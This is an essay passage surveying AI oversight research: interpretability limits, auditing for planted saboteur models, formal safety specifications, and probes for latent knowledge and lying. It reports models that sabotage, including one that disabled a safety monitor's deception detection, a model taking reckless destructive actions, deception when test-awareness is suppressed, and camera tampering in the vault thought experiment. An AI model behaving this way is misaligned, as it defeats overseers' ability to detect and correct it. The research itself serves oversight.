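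*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers combining about 20 of 3,200 features, some of them much rarer than others, as in real models. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation, which researchers would usually take as a good sign. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features recovered were among the most common. Autoencoders might well miss a feature for deception if the model seldom has reason to deceive anyone.

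Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with ones in which part of the network was random and had to stay random, or nearly so. The two kinds got nearly the same scores on the standard tests. On how well a written description predicts a feature's activity, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On changing one fact in a model without disturbing others, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Smith and colleagues had been confident that autoencoders find far more structure than chance would produce. They may be right, but the usual scores can't establish it.

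A separate problem is that the tools leave part of the activations unexplained. The shares reported for the gender experiment and the Jacobian lens don't measure how much of the model's computation is missing, because a small part of the activations can control an important decision.

### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get very reliable safeguards for advanced AI. In 2025 he argued against that view in a personal essay, partly in response to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He accepted that a deceptive system could say whatever people want to hear and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he objected that people hold tests of behaviour to a strict standard and interpretability to a lenient one, even though interpretability has problems just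 as deep.

He thought that no current line of research, with or without interpretability, would produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, by which he roughly meant a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He argued that the tools miss things, and that without known answers it is hard to measure whether they are improving. Models also seem to contain a huge number of messy rules of thumb besides the tidy structures that researchers describe. A capable system might arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Developers can also make a reading useless by training the model against it.

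The hardest problem is proving that something is absent. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten hides a dangerous aim, and that a tool raises an alarm for 60 per cent of these models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. After a clean reading, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. But the 60 per cent would be measured on models given a dangerous aim on purpose. If the tool catches only 20 per cent of real cases, a clean reading lowers the chance only to 8.6 per cent, and the developers have no way to tell which figure applies. An alarm is more useful because people can investigate it by other means. Nanda was therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to reveal a misaligned model than to clear an aligned one.

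Nanda still considered the work worth funding because an imperfect tool adds safety if its mistakes differ from those of the other safeguards. If tests of behaviour miss one dangerous model in ten and a tool for reading internals misses half, the two together miss 5 per cent if their errors are independent. If the tool fails on exactly the dangerous models that pass the tests, it adds nothing. Nanda proposed using probes that need little compute as a first filter to trigger more demanding checks. He also proposed using interpretability to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, which researchers would then test in other ways. He was less sure what might happen if large numbers of AI systems took over the research.

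Most of the replies agreed with him, but one pointed out that AI companies put far more effort into making a model's answers sound friendly than researchers put into their planted models. A real model's outputs could therefore reveal less than a planted model's, and its internals more by comparison, in which case the auditing experiments would underrate interpretability. The results in *AuditBench* are some evidence against this, because the internals became less useful when the researchers trained the models harder to keep a secret. But that training targeted only confession, and it took place after the researchers had planted the behaviour.

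Another commenter suggested a way around the problem of proving absence. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Others replied that even the best explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they describe, and that a reconstruction can include things nobody has noticed. The suggestion would also need a stricter definition of "understood" than researchers use now, because the exact strength of an autoencoder feature that everyone calls "tax law" could carry information unrelated to tax.

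### How much weight developers put on the readings

Anthropic's system cards, which report how it tested a new model, now regularly include readings of internals as evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had names such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The results of Korznikov and colleagues are a reason to be careful with such names.

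Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being in a test, and the model became more deceptive, by a larger margin than earlier models had. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but still released the model in April 2026. Changing a model's internals gives results that are easier to check than the name of a feature, because people can read what the model did afterward. However, the change may affect more than the representation of being in a test, and a model can misbehave because of the alteration itself. The altered models in *AuditBench*, for example, confessed to faults they didn't have.

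The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses the readings in a more limited way. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are "transgressive" while it takes them. The evidence for the actions comes from behavioural tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that the model is sometimes reckless doesn't depend on the readings. The claim that the model is aware of transgressing is harder to confirm.

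*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), an outside review of another model's card, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. It claims that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It also notes that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

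Anthropic uses Claude models to write code and run research for later models. In a risk report on whether the models might sabotage that work, it cites its pre-release audits as evidence that sabotage is unlikely. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested that evidence in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* by training three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixing them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each audit, and a researcher had two hours to judge the five models.

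He judged all five models correctly by reading transcripts of what they had said and done, and gave each saboteur a more than 97 per cent chance of trying to sabotage the company. In one transcript, a model that was supposed to repair a safety monitor had switched off the monitor's ability to detect deception. The automated agent on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs, because it lost the incriminating transcripts when it summarised thousands of them.

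The audit succeeded on a case with a known answer, but the case was easy and the success didn't depend on the internals. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteur models to hide their sabotage, and one model's written reasoning referred to its "hidden goal". The researchers suggest repeating the test with models that conceal their sabotage or detect that they are being tested.

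## Can people write down what must be proved?

The audit that caught Anthropic's planted saboteurs worked because a researcher could recognise sabotage when he read it. Checking a proof doesn't require that judgment, but it can only confirm the statement someone wrote down, which may not be what they meant.

Even sorting a list of numbers takes some care to specify. The output must be in ascending order:

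out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j

That alone lets through an empty list. Adding that the input and output must contain the same values still lets through a program that turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], so the specification has to count copies:

count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v

Together the two formulas allow exactly one output for any list of numbers. But they don't limit the running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one also satisfies them, and a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, the formulas also don't determine which of two customers named Smith comes first.

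The people making these repairs need to know what sorting is for and to imagine a bad program that would satisfy their formulas, but they don't need to be good at writing sorting programs. A programmer can do this for sorting in a few minutes, but it is much less clear that anyone can do it for "never harm people".

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table applies their eight levels to a hypothetical delivery robot that drives on the pavement.

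| Level | What the developers use | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No safety specification | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges | People watch recordings and decide whether the robot drove safely |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | An AI system applies the sentence "don't endanger anyone" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties | The robot never goes faster than 6 km/h |
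| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks for some human concepts | The robot never comes within a metre of anything a network classifies as a person |
| 5 | Formal specifications that AI assembles from parts, with people auditing every part | AI writes hundreds of rules about prams, dogs and kerbs, and people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive properties | Experts define physical injury formally and require that the robot never cause one |
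| 7 | A complete encoding of what people want, in every context | The specification also settles whether the street would be better off without delivery robots |

Level 1 is output-based oversight. Engineers already work at level 3, where they routinely specify that a controller must keep a drone inside a safe region or stop a robot from colliding with things. Nobody has come near level 7, which would require encoding what people want, and people who disagree about delivery robots want different things. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the choice of acceptable risks to collective deliberation.

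They expect specifications to become harder to write as systems become more general. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Telling someone to take aspirin for a headache is usually fine, but it could kill a person with a bleeding ulcer. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which brings back the problems of interpretability.

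Harm is also a vague concept. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions, and a natural one is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But the definition has to specify what "otherwise" means. If a chatbot talks a student out of studying medicine, she may be worse off than if she had become a doctor and better off than if she had dropped out after four years. "Never lies" and "always follows instructions" raise similar difficulties.

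### When a measure becomes a target

Engineers who can't define harm can use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law. A specification may therefore have to be very accurate if the system is good at planning.

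Two formal results that they cite make the law more precise. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a world in which several things that people value compete for limited resources, and a system's goal mentions only some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a railway can divide 100 units of effort between speed f and maintenance m, and that the result is worth this much to passengers:

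U = ln f + ln m

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of effort on speed or maintenance adds less to U than the one before, and having almost none of either is disastrous. The railway starts with 10 units on speed, 50 on maintenance and 40 unused, so U is about 6.2. A system that maximises only f will use the spare effort first, which raises U to 7.8 by f = 50, so its early results would impress anyone judging it. After that, it can raise f only by taking effort from maintenance. At f = 99 and m = 1, U is down to 4.6, and as m approaches zero, U falls without limit.

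Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete goal indefinitely drives total value arbitrarily low. They also showed that the outcome can improve if the goal takes the whole state of the world into account, or if people can update the goal over time. Updating works only if someone notices that something the goal leaves out, such as maintenance, is getting worse.

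In 2022 Joar Skalse and three co-authors studied when a proxy is safe to optimise. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal. In their setting, the value of a way of behaving is a sum over situations:

value = Σ (how often the behaviour leads to situation s) × (reward in s)

Suppose people want a cleaning robot to do kitchens and bathrooms, but the proxy counts only kitchens. If the robot goes from 5 of each per day to 6 kitchens and 3 bathrooms, the proxy rises from 5 to 6 while the true value falls from 10 to 9. Because both values are sums like these, there is nearly always some trade that raises one and lowers the other. A proxy is called unhackable if no such trade exists. Skalse et al. proved that if a system can choose among all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks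 every behaviour exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two treats all behaviours as equally good. The result is less restrictive if the system has only a fixed, finite list of behaviours.

Both results are about goals that a system maximises, whereas a safety specification is a condition that it must meet. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimise further. If the railway must keep m at 40 or more, a system that maximises speed will stop at f = 60 and m = 40, where U is still about 7.8. But this works because the condition covers maintenance. If passengers also depend on well-rested drivers and the specification omits drivers' rest, the system may cut that rest to gain speed, and the proof about maintenance will still be valid.

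### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics is a good place to measure how often statements miss what people meant, because there is usually an expert who can tell.

The best-known case comes from the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Problem 124 is about sums of powers. For example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, the powers of 4 are 1, 4, 16 and so on, and the powers of 7 are 1, 7, 49 and so on. A sum may use each power in each list at most once, so 6 = 1 + 4 + 1 is allowed because one 1 is a power of 3 and the other is a power of 7. The problem asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is such a sum, for any set of starting numbers d that are all at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

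In a harder version, the sums may not use the lowest powers. Without the three 1s, for example, nobody can make 6.

In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In a discussion among Lean users, preserved in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the statement was right before everyone went crazy. About three hours after the first message, Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easy one, published in 1997, and its solution appeared to have no bearing on the harder one, from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three others. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements, still listed the harder version as a conjecture in May 2026.

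The AI may have proved exactly what Erdős wrote but not what he meant. Bloom considered the proof correct for a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one place, though he speculated that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) therefore oversimplifies the case by citing it as a mistranslation that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof.

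Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, found many more cases. In December 2025 they ran an AI agent on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so no proof checker was involved. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of the most promising answers and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these addressed the problem Erdős intended.

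Most of the other 50 got conventions wrong because nobody had given the agent the site's definitions. A few problems contained copying errors or omissions. Problem 75 was copied accurately, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification can't help with any of this.

Even if 50 of 63 proofs are of the wrong statement, far fewer than four-fifths of the problems may have been misstated. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 open problems have an unintended easy reading, and that an AI system proves 40 of those and 1 per cent of the 950 sound ones. About 81 per cent of its proofs would be of the wrong statement, although only 5 per cent of the problems were faulty. If a later system proved half of the sound problems, that share would fall to about 8 per cent. Misstatement is a more serious problem for safety requirements,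 because a requirement may be false of a particular system. The accurate statement then has no proof, so a search for one can succeed only if the requirement was misstated.

Mathematical statements must also be translated into formal language, and errors get through even when experts review the translations. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which people with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review before accepting. Its maintainers have corrected 291 mistranslations, at least 83 per cent of which were errors in translating a source that was already clear. When they audited 100 statements that they had published as a test set, they found 14 that didn't match their sources, and they treat this as a lower bound.

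Of the 14 errors, seven were small changes that left the problem at least as hard, four made the statement impossible to prove, and three made it weaker than intended. In a safety requirement, the last kind is the most serious because it can let an unsafe system pass, whereas an unprovable requirement wastes time.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. With counting numbers, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A specification might require that an aircraft's fuel minus the fuel it needs never fall below zero. If the author uses counting numbers, every aircraft meets this requirement, even one with empty tanks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such errors and ran them on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs gave 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked certificate that the statement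 was faulty. These counts aren't error rates, because many of the versions overlap.

For software, the closest comparable figure comes from the vericoding benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues found that about a quarter of the successful solutions they sampled had specifications that were too weak or badly translated.

### Starting with properties that are easy to state

Tegmark and Omohundro put off specifying "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with cybersecurity. They think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place, stop after a set time or have a remote off switch.

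A competent security engineer can judge whether such a specification is right, and a more capable AI system doesn't change what a valid password is. This is the strongest of the defenders' replies, but even specifications of simple properties can have gaps. As an example of poor security, Tegmark and Omohundro claim that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the valid code would still have been correct. Once someone notices the gap, it is easy to close by also requiring codes that are hard to guess.

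Access control also covers only part of what people worry about. An AI agent that manages a company's accounts has valid credentials, and a proof about logging in doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards.

Specifying a whole system can be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so nobody can prove that a car's camera software always recognises one. But people can state that the car must not hit a pedestrian if they have a mathematical model of the street that includes pedestrians' positions.

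### Letting AI draft and people audit

Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to write specifications with AI's help. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases that two drafts treat differently. The last is the most useful because people don't have to read formulas. If one draft of the sorting specification counts copies and another doesn't, an AI system can point out that they differ on the input [3, 1, 3]. A person who can't read either draft can still see that [1, 3, 3] is the right output and [1, 3] is wrong.

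Google DeepMind already checks the statements in *Formal Conjectures* by having its prover AlphaProof regularly try to prove and disprove them. When people inspect the results, they mostly find mistranslations. This works because mathematicians have expectations about how hard a conjecture should be to prove, so they get suspicious when a famous one turns out to have a three-line proof. Few people have comparable expectations about proving that a new kind of AI system is safe.

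*OpenFrontiers* (2026) uses AI systems for the auditing as well. For each of 200 Lean statements, one AI reviewer compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and another looked for a loophole that made it easy to prove or refute. After at most two rounds of repairs, 139 statements passed both reviews and the other 61 had only minor problems. The researchers confirmed 50 of the statements in another way, by proving them with their known answers. For most of the rest, the evidence that the translation is right comes from AI reviewers.

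AI auditors have done worse in tests where people already knew where the errors were. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two language models on 92 problems with labelled errors. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct, so a person would have to read about three false alarms for every real error. The models were better at noticing a wrong definition or a missing condition than at judging whether a translation kept the mathematical meaning. Newer models would probably do better.

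An AI system that writes the specification for its own proof could choose whatever is easiest to prove. People can prevent this by settling the statement beforehand. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the Lean version used a statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, which nobody could have adjusted to suit the proof. The Lean version changed only technical details such as notation.

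All these methods need an evaluator who can judge the draft, or at least the cases that expose its gaps. This is easier in subjects where the cases are simple. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences to reduce the risk of mistranslation. A person can calculate a sequence's first few terms from its formal definition and compare them with the published ones. An overseer specifying safe behaviour for a power grid has no published list of right answers to compare against.

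### Using several specifications, or learning them

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications at once. For the sorting program, neither "the output is in order" nor "the output has the same items as the input" is enough alone (the second would allow a program that leaves the list unsorted), but together they are. Using several specifications helps less if they share a gap. For example, drafts by copies of one AI model might all omit the drivers' rest.

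Developers can also train a network to recognise concepts they can't define. At level 4, a proof might show that the delivery robot never comes within a metre of anything the network classifies as a person. If the network misses a child in a cardboard costume, the robot can hit the child without violating the specification. Almost anyone could label the training pictures for this network, so better training can reduce such errors. But if the concept is "advice that will do harm in the long run", the people who label the examples need the same competence as the evaluators in RLHF, and the theorem relies on a learned concept that works much like a reward model.

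Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge other problems with learning what people want. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different sets of preferences. Someone who always walks home along the river may like the water, dislike the traffic or want to save two minutes, and watching a thousand more walks won't show which. The inferred preferences can also depend heavily on assumptions about how people choose, and a learned reward function is hard to check by reading it.

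A further proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, does not require people to write down their preferences. It treats the person and the AI system as players in a game with a shared reward that only the person knows, which gives the system a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Developers would try to prove that the system's behaviour benefits the person, but the proof would require a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The person also has to know the answers to the system's questions.

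Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches have the same difficulty, because most of them also need a formal statement of what a system should optimise. The comparison holds for RLHF, whose reward model is such a statement, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a specification good enough for a guarantee.

### Hard to write, or impossible to recognise?

Evidence from mathematics strongly supports the claim that a good specification is hard to write, which is different from the claim that nobody could recognise one. Expert reviewers let through at least 14 faulty statements in 100, and even Erdős sometimes wrote something other than what he meant.

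The same evidence gives little support to the claim about recognition. Bloom explained within hours what was wrong with the celebrations over problem 124, and formalising problems has often helped mathematicians notice what they had left unsaid. Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978, for example, showed that it needed several extra conditions, which the website now includes. However, these counts can include only errors that somebody recognised. Researchers also seem not to have measured how well people audit specifications for the behaviour of AI systems, where they have no old paper to compare the formula with.

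People usually recognise a gap in a specification when they are shown a case that exposes it. Someone who can't read the specification can still see that an empty list is not a sorted version of [3, 1, 3]. But people may never be shown such a case if the AI system that drafted the specification knows of one and doesn't mention it. A second system that is rewarded for finding these cases would reduce that risk, provided the two systems don't cooperate.

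A specification can also fail because people can't judge the case. Suppose an AI system advises a central bank, and the specification requires that inflation stay between 1 and 3 per cent and unemployment below 6 per cent. A second system finds two policies that meet these conditions. One leaves pensioners poorer in thirty years and the other leaves young workers poorer now. Economists could easily read the specification, and they might agree that it leaves something out but still disagree about what to add. A more capable system could describe the consequences in more detail, but that wouldn't settle which outcome the specification ought to rule out.

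The bank could still use a proof that the adviser can't move money without authorisation, because its staff can tell whether a payment was authorised. It couldn't get a proof that the advice was good until its staff had decided what good advice would do for the pensioners and the young workers.

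## When the system knows more about the world than its checker

The central bank's staff can tell whether a payment was authorised because the evidence is in their own records. Overseers are worse off when only the AI system has worked out the deciding fact. Interpretability then has to extract the fact from the network, and nobody can look up whether the result is right. A proof can't take the fact into account unless the world model includes it.

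### Two reporters for one vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

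Some of those actions might put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, and the footage would look perfect. But a predictor that gets the later frames right must somehow compute that the camera no longer shows the room. In this sense it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the task of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge".

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI system runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens, and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases people can't follow.

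Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator uses the predictor's model of the world. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into a human category, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator infers what a person who saw the footage would believe. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers and training on them does not favor the translator. When a photograph is in front of the lens, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

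Human labelling mistakes would favour the simulator. If people mislabel 30 of 10,000 training cases, the translator's answers will differ from 30 labels, while a perfect simulator copies the mistakes and matches every label.

More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them. A more capable system might get around any number of cameras, and people would have to keep adding more. They looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and tested each idea by searching for a counterexample. One idea in ARC's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance when the predictor's internal state changes. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random number to choose among the situations that fit the footage, so its answers vary but reveal nothing about the diamond.

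ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The difficulty arises even with concepts everybody understands, such as a diamond being in a vault.

Reading the activations may not solve the problem, even though the two reporters compute their answers differently. Samuel Marks designed cognition-based oversight for this kind of pair, but he expected the method that removed gender from a classifier to fail here. He imagined one classifier that labels statements by whether they are true, according to the best guess of a model smarter than any person, and another that labels them by whether smart people think they are true. He thought researchers could mostly find the features behind each classifier's answers but would completely fail to tell which features were the intended ones. Features for "true" and "true according to smart humans"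 are active on the same texts wherever people can tell what is true, so choosing between the features is as hard as choosing between the classifiers.

Marks did see ways to make progress. If a classifier used a feature for the questioner's intelligence to decide what the answer is, rather than how to phrase it, that would be a warning sign even to someone who didn't know the answer. He also wanted researchers to interpret features by their role in the network's circuits. For example, a feature for "true according to smart humans" might depend on other features that represent people, while a feature for "true" might not.

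### Early searches for a direction of truth

Researchers had already begun to look for latent knowledge in real language models. In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues at Berkeley and Peking University proposed a way to do it without any labels. They took a question, added "Yes" in one copy and "No" in another, and trained a probe to turn the activations for each copy into a probability that the answer is true. Training made this quantity small, where p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability for "No":

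(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.05 gets a total penalty of 0.0025, one that gives 0.5 twice gets 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 twice gets 1.45.

On ten sets of questions, the method did better than asking the model directly. But the formula has no term for truth. Any property that holds for one answer and not the other can make its value small, including "a smart person would believe this". In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and five colleagues showed that this happens in practice. The probe could end up sorting answers by whether they agreed with a character in the prompt, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

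Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, used labels but made the test harder in another way. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the right answer from the activations. Their measure was the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. This score fell when Bob was present, and the best probe recovered 89 per cent of the loss, or 75 per cent on questions harder than those it was trained on. So a model's activations can contain the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. The researchers knew the right answers throughout, because they had planted the mistakes.

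### What the probes track

Canavan and colleagues tested whether such methods, with and without labels, still work when truth isn't the most prominent thing in the text. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. In another test, the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

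The results were also poor when dangerous cases were rare. The researchers trained probes and prompts on sequences of computer commands, at least 99 per cent of them safe, then used them to identify malicious sequences among new ones. Only one method scored above 0.75 on the true-above-false measure, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on a large model and 0.67 on a small one. Canavan and colleagues point out that people would use these methods where they have no right answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

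Drawing out what a model already knows can still be easier than teaching it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task at which language models far outperform people, guessing a blogger's gender from a post. A method that searches for labels that are consistent with each other according to the model made better use of this ability than human labels did. It did no better than chance at predicting the researchers' secret preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality. The method finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, which may not include "true, though no person would believe it".

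A probe's accuracy also depends on how statements are worded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote statements with typos, in unusual word order or in another language, and trained new probes on the results. Probes had separated true from false almost perfectly on simple statements in their original form, but they got steadily worse as the wording moved further from the model's likely training data, even for facts the model got right when asked the original question. If the same happens with unfamiliar ideas, probes would be less reliable on facts that no training text states, which is where overseers most need them.

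In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied it to sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 it scored close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The probe had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers it handled both kinds of sentence. But probes failed when checking a statement required the model to calculate something and store intermediate results.

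Researchers disagree about how general a direction for truth can be. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and don't transfer reliably. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple statements did reasonably well on harder question-answering, and that the directions were more consistent in more capable models. Overseers would want that trend to continue, but it was observed in models whose answers people can still check.

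Even a reliable probe may measure what a model believes rather than what is true. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that probes detect a model's beliefs, which can be wrong, and shows that their readings help predict whether the model will take back an answer. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a model's first answer in a conversation and applied it unchanged after the user replied. The reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. Such a reading could help an evaluator judge whether a model is sincere, but it wouldn't establish whether the model's answer is correct.

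The most encouraging result for the vault comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), in which researchers trained one probe to tell true statements from false ones and another to tell what people of a given era believed from what they would have rejected. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so in this case the model represented "true" separately from "true according to those people." The researchers could train both probes because we now know where the earlier era was wrong. Nobody can make an equivalent list of today's errors, but an overseer might hope that a direction trained on old errors also works on current ones. The researchers caution that their truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

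*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) looks for knowledge that a model is hiding. It adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't hiding anything. For each question, he subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from those for the correct one, then averages the differences over many questions to get a direction. On new questions, the option whose activations lie furthest along this direction is taken as the one the model recognises.

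In eight models instructed to give wrong answers, this test picked the right option 70 to 87 per cent of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it did so 28 to 40 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. When developers had deleted the knowledge from a model, recognition fell to about the same level, so the test can help distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't. Dingeto warns that training a model to disguise its recognition can defeat the test.

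Such tests can also use deception that researchers didn't plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that avoid or misstate certain facts. One of them, Qwen3-32B, scored about 43 per cent for honesty and lied in 37 per cent of its responses, while an uncensored model scored 94 per cent for honesty. The researchers still had to know the censored facts to score the answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) makes this requirement explicit and discards every question on which the model's ordinary answer doesn't match the accepted one.

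*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that developers vary the strength of oversight during training, tell the model how strong the oversight is, and ask it once deployed to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The model could learn that the right answer is the one evaluators converge on as they improve, or it could learn to simulate smarter and smarter people, up to the smartest who took part.

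### Six levels of world model

A proof about the vault would need a specification such as "the diamond never leaves the pedestal" and a world model in which the diamond has a position. If the world model only predicts camera images, the specification can only be about camera images, and a photograph of the diamond placed in front of the lens would satisfy it.

As with specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. The last column of this table adds what people would have to judge for themselves.

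| Level | World model | What people would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Whether the system's behaviour is acceptable |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Whether its predictions come true |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many possible causal models | Whether it takes established scientific models seriously enough |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI, that experts audit in full | Every part of the model |
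| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | The laws, and how they apply to the case |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Only the specification |

Level 5 suits the program that adds binary numbers, since no fact about the outside world could make its sums wrong. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know the conditions or can control them. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can do the same for human users, the world economy or a fragile ecosystem, and expect AI to build much of the model in those cases. They also suggest mixing levels, with strong models of the machinery and weaker ones of the people around it.

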